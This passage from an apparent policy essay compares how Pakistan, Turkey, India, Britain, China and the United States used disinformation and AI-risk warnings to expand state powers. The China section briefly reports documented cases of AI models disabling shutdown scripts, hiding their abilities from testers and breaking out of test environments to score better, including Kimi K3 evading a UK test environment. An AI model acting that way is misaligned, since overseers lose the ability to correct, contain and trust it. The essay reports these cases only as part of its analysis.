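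A fitting response would have been much narrower. Parliament could have made it a crime to impersonate someone with synthetic audio or video in order to incite violence or commit fraud, and left such cases to ordinary courts. American platforms already tend to remove Baloch Liberation Army pages when Pakistan asks, because the United States lists the group as a terrorist organisation. The Express Tribune exposed the deepfake of the army's spokesman on 8 May, while the fighting continued, without relying on Section 26A.

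Warnings about AI may matter more in justifying the next set of powers. A bill introduced in September 2025 would make internet providers and platforms liable if they failed to remove prohibited content promptly. If the government also created the response unit proposed in Dawn, intelligence officers and the army's media wing would help decide what was false in the first minutes of a crisis, when the army would have most to hide. In December 2025 Chaudhry accused Khan of running a "scientific system" of coordinated trolls, according to The News' *Key points from ISPR DG's fiery presser* (2025). A unit built to counter Indian deepfakes could easily target those alleged trolls instead.

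## Turkey, India and Britain: false-news powers under different courts

Aschenbrenner and the supporters of ordinary regulation all count on courts to restrain the state. Comparing Turkey, India and Britain is one way to test that assumption. Officials in all three countries warned that false information online threatened public order, and their governments created new powers or monitoring teams. But the countries' courts and newspapers differ greatly in how well they can resist a government.

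### Turkey's false-information offence

Members of parliament from Turkey's governing party, the AKP, and its nationalist ally introduced a bill on false information in May 2022. Parliament passed it on 13 October, and the new offence it created, article 217/A of the penal code, took effect five days later. The article applies to anyone who publicly spreads false information about the country's security, public order or general health, if their sole aim is to create anxiety, fear or panic and the information is liable to disturb public peace. The penalty is one to three years in prison, increased by half for people who hide their identity or act for an organisation.

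It was unclear what these terms meant even before parliament voted. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Joint Opinion on the Draft Amendments to the Penal Code* (2022) compared three English versions of the draft, two of which came from the Turkish authorities. One punished "misleading" information, which can be true, while another punished "false information contrary to the facts". The commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, took these differences as a sign that the terms were too unclear for a criminal offence.

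The bill's sponsors said they were following Germany, France and Britain, among others. The commission found that those countries had mostly put duties on platforms. Germany's 2017 law made social networks handle complaints about hate speech and other criminal content. A French law of 2018 created an emergency procedure to stop false claims from spreading on a massive scale during election campaigns. According to the commission, neither these laws nor the British bill of the time let prosecutors charge a person for spreading false information. Human rights groups had warned that the German law would set a dangerous precedent for other governments, and Turkey later cited it to support a much harsher measure.

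The commission accepted that disinformation is a serious problem and that Turkey had a legitimate reason to act. But Turkish law already covered the most dangerous falsehoods, so the commission saw no pressing need for a new crime and advised against creating one. Parliament passed the bill six days later.

Ministers and party leaders promised restraint. Mahir Ünal, a senior AKP member of parliament, said that disinformation meant a deliberate, coordinated campaign over time, and that nobody would face trial for predicting an earthquake or the price of the dollar. But article 217/A does not require coordination or a campaign. PEN Norway's *Criminal sanctions for every comment! Another barrier for journalism* (2025) points out that the writer Erol Mütercimler had been tried for predicting on television in 2016 that a dollar would cost ten lira, and it cost nineteen by the time his trial finished.

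According to MLSA's *Censorship Law Cases* (2026), the justice minister, Bekir Bozdağ, said the article was for cases that disrupt social peace. He cited the Gezi protests that began over an Istanbul park in 2013, the 2014 unrest over the Syrian Kurdish town of Kobani, and the fighting in Kurdish towns in 2015 and 2016. All three happened at least six years before the bill, which suggests the government had long wanted to punish what people say during unrest.

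Opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the article. In November 2023 the court refused by seven votes to five. The majority reasoned that the article was not vague because a prosecutor must prove every element of the offence, including the sole intent to cause fear. The court's president, Zühtü Arslan, dissented, warning that the state could acquire a "monopoly on truth". The dissenting judges also thought that protection depended on the hope that officials would read the article in good faith, not on its text.

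### Thousands of suspects and a dozen convictions

A governing-party member of parliament released the Justice Ministry's figures for the first two years, which PEN Norway reports.

| | 2022, from 18 October | 2023 | 2024, to 10 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 139 | 2,381 | 1,668 |
| Suspects | 216 | 2,515 | 1,859 |
| Investigations that led to trial | Not given | 223 | 161 |
| Convictions | Not given | 5 | 7 |
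| Convictions deferred | Not given | 15 | 16 |
| Acquittals | Not given | 72 | 77 |
| People arrested | 3 | 24 | 6 |

Prosecutors in Turkey investigated 4,590 people, but only about one investigation in eleven led to a trial. Of the 192 trials with a recorded result, 149 ended in acquittal. In another 31, the court deferred its verdict, which keeps the conviction off the defendant's record unless they commit another offence within five years. Only twelve ended in an ordinary conviction, but judges ordered 33 people arrested and jailed at some point.

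Judges acquitted more than three-quarters of defendants, which a defender of the law could cite as evidence that the courts are working. The MLSA, a Turkish legal-aid group for journalists, thinks the trial itself is the punishment, because a defendant can spend months or years paying lawyers and fearing jail before an acquittal. Both can be true, since an acquittal keeps a reporter out of prison but can't give back the time or reassure an editor who is deciding whether to run the next story. The low conviction rate is good evidence that prosecutors bring weak cases, but it doesn't measure how many articles the law deterred people from writing.

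Most suspects were not journalists. MLSA counted at least 65 journalists under investigation by February 2025, or about 1.4% of the ministry's total a few months earlier. Journalists made up more than 72% of the defendants in the cases that MLSA monitored, but MLSA looks for cases involving journalists. Outsiders know little about what the other suspects posted. Some may have spread dangerous rumours, such as a false report after an earthquake that a dam had burst.

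### Earthquakes, fighter jets and a death notice

Two earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people in southern Turkey on 6 February 2023. Prosecutors charged Evrim Kepenek, a journalist who reported on how the disaster agency distributed aid, and a court acquitted her two years later. Another journalist, Yüsra Batıhan, and a sociologist, Veli Saçılık, each received a deferred ten-month sentence over reports or posts about the earthquakes. Ahmet Kanbal's trial, over a broadcast that criticised the agency's response, was still going on when MLSA published its report. A government has good reason to correct false rumours during a rescue, but article 217/A also gives prosecutors a way to act against accurate reports that the rescue is failing, which the government has reason to fear.

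Several cases involve the security establishment. In November 2023 police detained Tolga Şardan, who had written about an intelligence agency report on the judiciary. In December 2024 prosecutors began investigating Özlem Gürses for remarks about the armed forces on her YouTube channel, and she presented her programme under house arrest until February.

The clearest example is the case of the reporter Fırat Fıstık, who wrote on 14 November 2024 that the Defence Ministry had arranged to buy cooling fluid for its F-4 fighter jets from an Israeli company. He cited the ministry's website. The ministry filed a criminal complaint the same day, and two years later an Istanbul court gave him a suspended sentence of 15 months, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish courts give 2 journalists suspended sentences* (2026). The story was embarrassing because Turkey's government was strongly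 critical of Israel. Even if Fıstık had got a detail wrong, a report about coolant seems unlikely to have caused a panic.

On the same day, a court in the western city of Aydın gave İrem Delice the same sentence. Her newspaper had reported the death of a local woman, Gülşen Erdoğan, under a headline that gave only her surname, which is also the president's. The publisher said the headline was careless at worst. Delice had by then spent 76 days in jail. CPJ's *Journalist İrem Delice arrested in Turkey on suspicion of ‘spreading disinformation’* (2026) reports that a judge sent her there after prosecutors appealed against her release. The headline could have alarmed readers by making them think the president had died, but a correction would have fixed that in minutes. To convict her, the court had to find that her sole aim was to spread fear.

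That requirement of a sole aim is strict on paper. It has protected defendants who could wait for a sympathetic judge, but it did not stop prosecutors from opening cases or judges from jailing people before trial. The MLSA wrote early in 2026 that every finished case against a journalist had ended in acquittal, but its own table lists Batıhan as a journalist with a deferred sentence. The two November convictions further weaken the pattern.

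Prosecutors have also used the article more often against people outside journalism. In 2026 two former leaders of Turkey's main business association received deferred sentences under the article and on a charge of trying to influence the judiciary. The president of the Istanbul Bar Association and ten board members were acquitted. The journalists' union says prosecutors have also used the article against union members, environmental activists and pensioners protesting against poverty, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom.

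By spring 2026 the Turkish authorities had accused 83 journalists 114 times, according to bianet, an independent news site that cites a data-journalism outlet. The International Press Institute and its partners used the same count in April when they called for repeal (IPI, 2026). In October a court jailed İsmail Arı, who investigates corruption in public institutions, after a complaint from the former head of the broadcasting regulator, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish court jails journalist after complaint by former broadcasting regulator chief* (2026). It was his second time in jail that year.

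The press that documents these cases is shrinking. The news site T24 shut down between July and September 2026, according to bianet's *Government steps up censorship and imprisonment of journalists* (2026). The authorities seized the broadcaster Sözcü TV in November, about a month after they seized Halk TV, according to CPJ's *Turkey / Europe & Central Asia*. Article 217/A was one of several tools in this campaign and probably not the most powerful, since the government can take over a television station instead of convicting its reporters one by one.

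Turkey has since extended the same approach to computer security. A March 2025 law makes it a crime to report a data leak before the authorities have confirmed it, according to a summary in CPJ's *disinformation law*. Officials who lose citizens' data can therefore decide when the public may learn of it.

Turkey's false-news law fits the definition of capture. Disinformation is a real problem there, but older laws already covered its worst forms. Ministries and prosecutors have used the new offence to protect the state from reporting. The courts have reduced the harm to many individual defendants but have not narrowed the power.

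### India's government fact-checkers

India's government gave itself the power to decide which statements about its own work were false. Under a rule of 6 April 2023, an official fact-checking unit could identify online posts about "any business of the Central Government" as "fake or false or misleading", and platforms then had to make reasonable efforts to keep those posts off their services. A platform that failed to do so would lose its safe harbour, which normally protects it from liability for what its users post.

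Unlike Turkey's law, this rule didn't expose anyone to prison for a post. But it could have removed far more speech, because platforms would act on the government's word without a trial. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and an association of magazines challenged it in the Bombay High Court.

The Supreme Court of India's *Editors Guild of India versus Union of India* (2024) records that the government promised the Bombay judges in April 2023 not to appoint the unit for the time being, and extended the promise eleven times. In January 2024 the two judges disagreed, so the case went to a third, who declined on 11 March to suspend the rule while he considered it. Nine days later the government appointed the Press Information Bureau, its press office, as the fact-checking unit. The Supreme Court suspended the appointment the next day, about a month before a general election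 began.

The arguments in the Supreme Court are relevant to almost any law of this kind. Tushar Mehta, the government's lawyer, said that existing powers to block websites were not entirely adequate against false news. He added that a platform could attach a disclaimer to a post or defend it in court instead of deleting it. Darius Khambata, for the challengers, replied that a platform would have no commercial reason to do either, because deleting the post would do it almost no harm, while defending the post would put its safe harbour at risk. He thought this was also why no platform had joined the challenge.

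Khambata's reply is convincing because the user, who wants the post to stay up, was not the one facing the penalty. The Indian government had assured the court that it would leave satire and political opinion alone. Khambata's colleague Gautam Bhatia argued that a promise to apply an unconstitutional rule fairly cannot make it constitutional, and his point applies equally to the promises Turkish ministers gave.

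One of the original judges, Neela Gokhale, had tried to save the rule by reading limits into it, for example that it applied only to deliberate or reckless falsehoods and that a disclaimer would be enough. The other, Gautam Patel, saw it as self-interested censorship, as Gupta (2024) puts it in *Judgment Matrix*, a comparison of the opinions. The third judge, A. S. Chandurkar, sided with Patel on 20 September 2024, and the Bombay High Court struck the rule down six days later. *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024) records Chandurkar's view that the phrase "fake or false or misleading" was vague and overbroad without a definition, that the rule would have a chilling effect on platforms, and that no government concession could rescue it.

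Indian and Turkish judges reached different answers to much the same question, but both decisions were close. One more vote for the rule in Bombay would have saved it, and two more votes against article 217/A would have annulled it. The independence of Indian courts therefore does not explain the whole difference. Timing also mattered a great deal. India's fact-checking unit never removed a post under the rule, because the government had promised to wait and the Supreme Court then in effect held it to that promise. Turkey's court ruled more than a year after prosecutors had started using article 217/A, by which time they had named well over two thousand suspects.

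A legal scholar writing for Verfassungsblog (2024) agreed with the Bombay judgment but thought the court had focused too narrowly on whether the government may declare information false. A government that cannot label a post false may still be able to call it unlawful and order its removal.

### Three hours to remove a post

India's next set of rules did concern AI. In October 2025 the government published a draft that would have required a label covering at least a tenth of any AI-made image. The technology ministry's final version, issued on 10 February 2026, dropped the minimum size but kept the duty to label. It took effect on 20 February. *Summary Note* (2026), from the law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, calls the ten-day timetable aggressive.

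The rules cover audio, images and video artificially created or altered to appear real. Platforms must label such material prominently and attach markers that show its origin, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). They must also remind users at least every three months of the consequences of breaking the rules (SCC Online, 2026). The labelling duty is a fairly modest response to deepfakes, because it leaves the material online and gives officials no say over whether a political message is true.

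The deadline for removing posts is more worrying. Platforms now have three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after an official notice, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026). The government presented the rules as a response to deepfakes, but the shorter deadlines apply to all content, as LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) explains, including posts written without AI.

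A forged nude image or a fake video of a religious killing can do most of its damage within hours, so removing it after a day and a half may be too late to prevent much harm. That is a good argument for a short deadline for such material. The argument is much weaker for a written allegation of corruption, where somebody has to find out whether the notice is lawful. A platform will rarely have time to take legal advice in three hours, and it still risks losing its safe harbour if it leaves the material up. The incentive that Khambata described in 2024 is therefore stronger under the new deadline than under the old one.

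The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology itself seems to have worked in a hurry. Sixteen days after issuing the rules, it published a correction, *Corrigenda* (2026), because part of the original cited India's code of criminal procedure but left out a necessary citation of the penal code.

Indian courts have been less hostile to removal notices than they were to the fact-checking unit. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected a challenge by X, the social media company, to Sahyog, a government portal through which officials send such notices. The two rulings concern different powers and are legally consistent. But a ministry that wants a post removed may not care which power it uses, and the notices can achieve much of what the fact-checking unit would have done. The judgment against the unit is still valuable, because officials who send a notice must at least claim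 that the post breaks some law.

### Britain's monitoring units

Turkey had named Britain as a model in 2022, and a year later Britain's Online Safety Act created a crime of sending false messages. A prosecutor must prove that the sender knew the message was false and intended it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to someone likely to see it. The offence does not apply to recognised news publishers. Delice's and Fıstık's newspapers would probably have been safe under such a law.

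The offence had an early test in summer 2024. An attacker murdered three girls in Southport, and riots followed after people spread a false story online that the killer was an asylum seeker. One man went to prison for three months after pretending in a livestream to be running from rioters. Police also arrested a woman who had shared a false name for the killer, but dropped the case for lack of evidence. Both cases concerned a real emergency, and the second suggests that having to prove the sender knew the information was false limits the offence's use.

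British governments have used less visible methods too. In 2019 ministers set up the Counter Disinformation Unit in the culture department, initially to watch for false claims around elections. During the pandemic it tracked claims about the virus and reported posts that might break platforms' terms, leaving the platforms to decide whether to act. A separate team in the Cabinet Office did similar work, with help from the 77th Brigade, an army unit that specialises in information and influence.

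In January 2023 the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch published files that several people had obtained by asking the government for records about themselves. Officials or their contractors had logged criticism of pandemic policy by David Davis, a Conservative MP, Peter Hitchens, a newspaper columnist, and Carl Heneghan, a professor of medicine at Oxford. A former soldier told the group that the army's 77th Brigade had been watching what people in Britain posted online.

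The government replied that the Counter Disinformation Unit used public posts to study narratives, had never tracked individuals, and had a blanket ban on referring material from politicians, political parties or journalists to platforms. The claim about tracking may be literally true, because a report about a narrative will name people who voice it. But that would hardly reassure an elected politician who finds his lawful opinions in a file about disinformation. The files are good evidence that the monitoring spread to ordinary critics, but they are weak evidence of censorship because they do not show that platforms removed posts as a result.

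The government moved the unit to its new technology department in 2023 and renamed it the National Security Online Information Team. The new name may better describe the unit's work on foreign propaganda, but it also labels all of its work as national security. British law lets departments withhold records on national security grounds, so people named in the team's future files may find it harder to obtain them. During the 2024 riots, the team wrote to TikTok about posts that included the claim of "two-tier" policing, meaning that police treat some groups more harshly than others, according to emails that a committee of the US House of Representatives released a year later. Some posts that week incited violence, but the claim about policing is a political opinion.

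Ofcom, the communications regulator, has proposed a more open approach. In June 2025 it consulted on requiring certain large platforms to prepare crisis protocols for handling a surge of illegal content. Officials would have a smaller role in judging individual posts, and Parliament has defined in law what counts as illegal. The proposal's effect would still depend largely on who could declare a crisis and whether platforms kept public records of officials' removal requests.

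British courts played almost no part in this. A citizen can challenge a criminal charge or an order to delete a post, but a judge has very little to strike down when a team reads public posts and emails companies. The people named in the files did not know the files existed. A legal right to see one's own records, together with newspapers willing to print the results, was the check that worked.

Canada's armed forces went further than Britain's in 2020. Early in the pandemic, the command responsible for military operations planned to influence the Canadian public, using methods similar to those it had used in Afghanistan, to head off civil disobedience and strengthen the government's messages. Neither the cabinet nor any minister had asked for this. The chief of the defence staff, General Jonathan Vance, halted the campaign that spring. A retired major-general, Daniel Gosselin, later investigated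 and found that commanders had thought they did not need higher approval. The public learned most of the details in 2021 from records that a newspaper had requested. The warning about disorder came from inside the military and had no audience outside it, so the case does not fit the usual account of securitization well.

### Comparing many countries

Three countries are too few to settle how much courts matter, so researchers have studied larger groups. In a 2023 study for the Center for International Media Assistance, Gabrielle Lim and Samantha Bradshaw found that 78 countries had passed or amended laws against false or misleading information between 2011 and 2022. They examined the laws' wording, definitions of falsehood and possible effects on journalists. Peter Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied 11 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, where the number of such laws and regulations rose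 from 17 to 31 between 2016 and 2020. They compared the laws with known cases of enforcement and concluded that punishment did little to reduce the harm of false information but discouraged open debate.

Both are mainly surveys of laws and cases. They establish that these powers have spread quickly and that governments in many places misuse them, but they can't show how free the press in those countries would have been without the laws. A researcher could compare press-freedom scores before and after a law passed, using similar countries without one as a control. However, governments often pass such laws before an election or during unrest, when they may already be planning to arrest reporters. Turkey passed article 217/A seven months before a presidential election. If its press-freedom score fell afterwards, either the law or the wider crackdown could be the cause, and both might have been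 part of the same plan.

A better test would look at governments that wanted a power and failed to get it, because they had the intention without the law. India is close to such a case. After the Bombay court struck down the fact-checking unit in 2024, the government kept its system of removal notices and, less than 18 months later, cut the time for obeying them to three hours. One country can't prove a general rule, and some officials probably had good reasons to worry about deepfakes. But the sequence suggests that a government may want a power just as much after a court has changed the form it can take.

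Judges still made a large difference to individuals. Indian critics of the government never faced an official fact-checker who could threaten their platform, while Delice spent 76 days in jail over a headline. The Turkish acquittals show that even courts under pressure can free people, though often too late. Courts seem to protect the public best when they can suspend a power before officials use it and when the people affected know the power exists.

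## China: one set of rules for dangerous AI and for political speech

In China the same regulator deals with false information and the risk of an AI catastrophe, whereas the laws on false information in Turkey, India and Britain have little to do with that risk. The regulator often uses the same word for both, *anquan* (安全), which can mean "safety" or "security". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that in Chinese policy the word covers extreme risks from AI, the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content. China's safety assessments for chatbots mostly test whether their answers are acceptable, though foreigners may assume they test for dangerous abilities.

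### What the 2023 measures require

The main binding rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven agencies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

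The first duty in Article 4 is to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national virtues. The article repeats existing bans on inciting subversion, harming the nation's image and undermining social stability, alongside bans on promoting terrorism, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Duties to prevent discrimination, respect copyright and protect privacy come after these.

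A company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, companies do this before they launch a chatbot. The requirement therefore depends on a service's possible influence on the public, not on whether its model could help someone make a virus. The measures also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public. A laboratory could train a model capable of evading its controls and use it internally for months without filing anything under these rules. Howard's proposal to regulate the use of AI but not its development has the same gap.

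Providers must keep users' prompts confidential, but they must also record and report anyone they find using the service for illegal activities. Penalties for breaking the measures come from several existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, whose maximum penalties rose on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Linklaters, the CAC often summons a company for an interview before punishing it, which gives the company a chance to fix the problem.

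### How a developer tests a chatbot

The details are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but one of its purposes is to support the filing process, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it. Its drafters came from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, from universities, and from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

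An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Developers must collect keywords for spotting forbidden content and write test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group, in the standard's order | Risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values, from subversion to pornography | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as copying protected work | 5 | No minimum | 20 |
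| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | No minimum | 20 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine | 2 | No minimum | 20 |

The keyword library must have at least 10,000 entries in all, and the developer must update it every week.

A company preparing a chatbot that handles only Chinese text must check a random sample of a website before collecting training data from it. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must leave the site out. It must repeat the check on any data it collects. After filtering the data, its staff must read at least 4,000 items, of which no more than 4% may be bad. Software then checks at least a tenth of all the data, where the limit is 2%.

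The company also writes at least 2,000 questions that might provoke a bad answer. It asks the model at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and staff judge the answers. Software judges a sample of the same size. In each sample, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Two further question banks test when the model refuses to answer, one with at least 500 questions it should refuse and the other with at least 500 it should answer. The company draws at least 300 from each. With samples of 300, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The permitted questions must include some on China's political system, history, and heroes and martyrs, so a model that refused everything on those subjects would probably fail. The developer therefore has to produce a chatbot that talks about Chinese politics in an acceptable way.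 Its answers may influence users more than refusals would, because a refusal shows them that something is missing.

The two refusal rates quantify what *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A strict filter catches innocent people and causes resentment, while a loose one misses real opponents. Better technology can reduce both kinds of error, but officials still have to choose which they would rather risk.

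The pass marks give officials little control over any single subject. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 about inciting subversion, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. A model could answer all 25 badly and still score 97.5% if its other answers were acceptable. The refusal test has the same weakness. The threat of having to suspend a service probably does more than the pass marks to keep developers careful.

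The 31 risks do not include loss of human control or help with weapons of mass destruction. A recipe for nerve gas might count as promoting terrorism or endangering health, but a developer could meet every testing minimum without asking its model for one. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the February 2024 technical document that preceded the standard (archived by AGORA), directed providers to pay attention to "long-term risks". The 2025 standard omits that clause, but it includes useful protections unrelated to politics, such as checks for hidden back doors in a model and a simple way for users to keep their prompts out of training.

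Once a service launches, the standard also requires its provider to screen what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden content, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. Because providers must also report illegal activity, this screening can make a chatbot a source of information for the police.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials and experts discuss catastrophe mainly in another document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. A standards committee, TC260, has published a version every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Sheehan and Singer describe the 2025 version, Framework 2.0, as non-binding advice that can quickly become technical standards.

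The drafters warn that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and they recommend that developers keep such sensitive material out of training data. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, summarises a loss-of-control scenario in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The proposed precautions include circuit breakers, "one-click control" for extreme situations, and leaving people the final say over important decisions.

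The same framework covers "information content risks", the usual official heading for material the party wants to control, and social order more broadly. The 2024 version criticised AI for changing traditional views on employment, fertility and education and so challenging the "traditional social order". The 2025 version was more concrete, describing falling demand for labour, weaker independent learning and emotional dependence on chatbots. Many Western researchers share those worries, but a government that treats changing views on having children as a safety problem is defining safety very broadly.

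TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, goes further on loss of control. It warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond people's ability to foresee or manage it. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to get a better score. The last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face, which the framework does not name. The framework calls for shared international norms on catastrophic risk. But one of its principles puts threats to national security and threats to human survival in the same sentence, and its list of risks includes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software.

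Officials have also begun to write more specific rules. May 2026 guidelines on AI agents require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and list "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Straits Times. In August a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*, a report for European standards bodies, records that TC260's working group on AI security introduced two projects for mandatory standards that spring. The group's 89 member organisations include the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

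### Which came first

One explanation for this mixture is that censorship, such as a ban on harming the nation's image, sounds more respectable when it is called AI safety, and foreigners who would never endorse censorship may endorse safety. The translations complicate this account, because the English title given to the standard in China began "Basic security requirements", and an American research centre chose "safety" when it translated the text. The official English version of the Framework, however, does use "safety" throughout.

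A rival explanation is that the party had already built its censorship system and didn't need AI safety to justify it, while its concern about losing control of AI is sincere. The timing of the rules strongly supports the claim about censorship. Since March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the CAC has required large platforms to register recommendation algorithms that can affect "public opinion" or "social mobilization", according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. The 2023 measures applied the same test to generative AI. According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a draft of the testing requirements prohibited largely the same content as older rules that covered everything online. An explicit loss-of-control scenario first appeared in September 2024, two and a half years after the registry began.

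So warnings of catastrophe did not give Chinese officials the idea of controlling political speech through AI rules, or the power to do it. Because the demand for control came first, China is a poor example of capture through those warnings. The warnings could still help officials in the future, though, because a tool built for a real danger can later be used against critics. In 2022, during the pandemic, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. The codes were part of a real public health system, and officials needed no new law to misuse them.

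To prevent a loss of control, China's coming AI law would need to cover models inside laboratories, which the 2023 measures exempt. Inspectors with that access could look for models that resist shutdown, but also for politically unacceptable research. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten the country's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security across the board. The hacking threat is real, but Chen heads an intelligence agency. He described a danger to the nation, while the Framework's references to human survival resemble macrosecuritization.

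It is hard to establish whether China's leaders sincerely fear dangerous AI, but some evidence suggests they do. Sheehan and Singer found that Framework 2.0 was aimed mainly at Chinese readers. The CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, although a United Nations meeting the following week would have offered a foreign audience. Within four months of the 2024 version, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, which would be a lot of work if the framework were only for diplomatic show. The party also has a selfish reason to worry, since it could not control an AI that had escaped human control. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

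The main reason for doubt is that official concern about losing control of AI has so far led to few demands on Chinese developers. They have to meet the standard's numerical targets on socialist values, but it has no such target for loss of control. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in practice. The concern is probably sincere but not yet a priority.

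### Citing Chinese rules abroad

Foreign researchers overstate the Framework when they cite it as a commitment by the Chinese state. The mistake is easy to make because China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes version 3.0 to "the Chinese government", whereas Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) attributes it to TC260, working under the CAC's guidance. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), says the Framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick for companies. It is good evidence of what Chinese experts and regulators think, and of what they may soon require, but it doesn't bind China to do anything for other countries.

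The national standard is a poor model as a whole because its test includes political rules. Parts of the method are worth copying, such as new questions every month and a limit on needless refusals, but anyone who recommends the standard should name the clauses they mean. Turkey cited Germany's law on social networks to justify a harsher one, and a government that wanted obedient chatbots could cite praise for China's standard in the same way.

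Passing the standard also provides little information about catastrophic risk. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. None of the standard's pass marks measure a model's ability to do this.

The overlap between Chinese and Western concerns is useful for an international agreement even if the motives differ. Negotiators would do better to describe a specific behaviour, such as a model copying itself to other computers without permission, than to promise "AI safety", because the two languages divide up that idea differently. They could then ask whether developers in both countries test for that behaviour before using a model internally, and whether outsiders can see the results. A Chinese rule requiring such tests would be much stronger evidence of commitment than another edition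 of the Framework. The two mandatory standards are an early place to look for such a rule.

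## The United States: security agencies and the most capable models

Officials in Pakistan, Turkey, India and Britain acted mostly on fears about false information, and China controlled speech before there was any official fear of losing control of AI. The United States is a better test of whether warnings about AI itself expand security powers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models could find and exploit flaws in much of the world's software. Within two months the president had given the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in evaluating such models. Earlier that year the Pentagon had used national-security law against Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on what the military could do with its AI.

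### A model that finds software flaws

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of security flaws in a few weeks that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance, and in many cases it also worked out how an attacker could use them.

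One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to attack. It let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tools had run that line five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

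Finding flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, so Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It expected attackers to have a comparable tool soon and wanted these organisations to fix the flaws first.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to advertise a model as too dangerous to sell to everyone. But its warning was much easier to check than a forecast of human extinction, because the maintainers of these three programs could examine the flaws, and they fixed them.

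The company described the danger as partly one of national security, writing that "the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology" and that governments had an essential role in assessing and reducing the risks. It had already discussed the model with American officials. It suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public agencies might eventually run large cybersecurity projects of this kind, and did not propose putting an intelligence agency in charge.

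### The draft that Trump would not sign

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI in front of technology executives on 21 May, but he cancelled the event. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). The lobbying firm BGR wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Trump reportedly changed his mind after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

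An earlier draft asked developers to give the government 90 days of early access to their most advanced models, but the order Trump signed on 2 June asks for 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). It is less clear whether Trump's refusal to sign a previous version led to the shorter period. BGR calls the signed order a scaled-back version of the text he rejected. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed order is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May, one day after the cancelled event. If that draft was the text Trump rejected, officials had dropped the 90-day request before he refused to sign, and he accepted almost the same order twelve days later.

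White House officials, rather than Congress or a court, restrained the agencies, out of concern that a long review would slow American companies down. Officials on both sides cited national security, some to argue for inspecting the models and others to argue for staying ahead of China.

### What the June order allows

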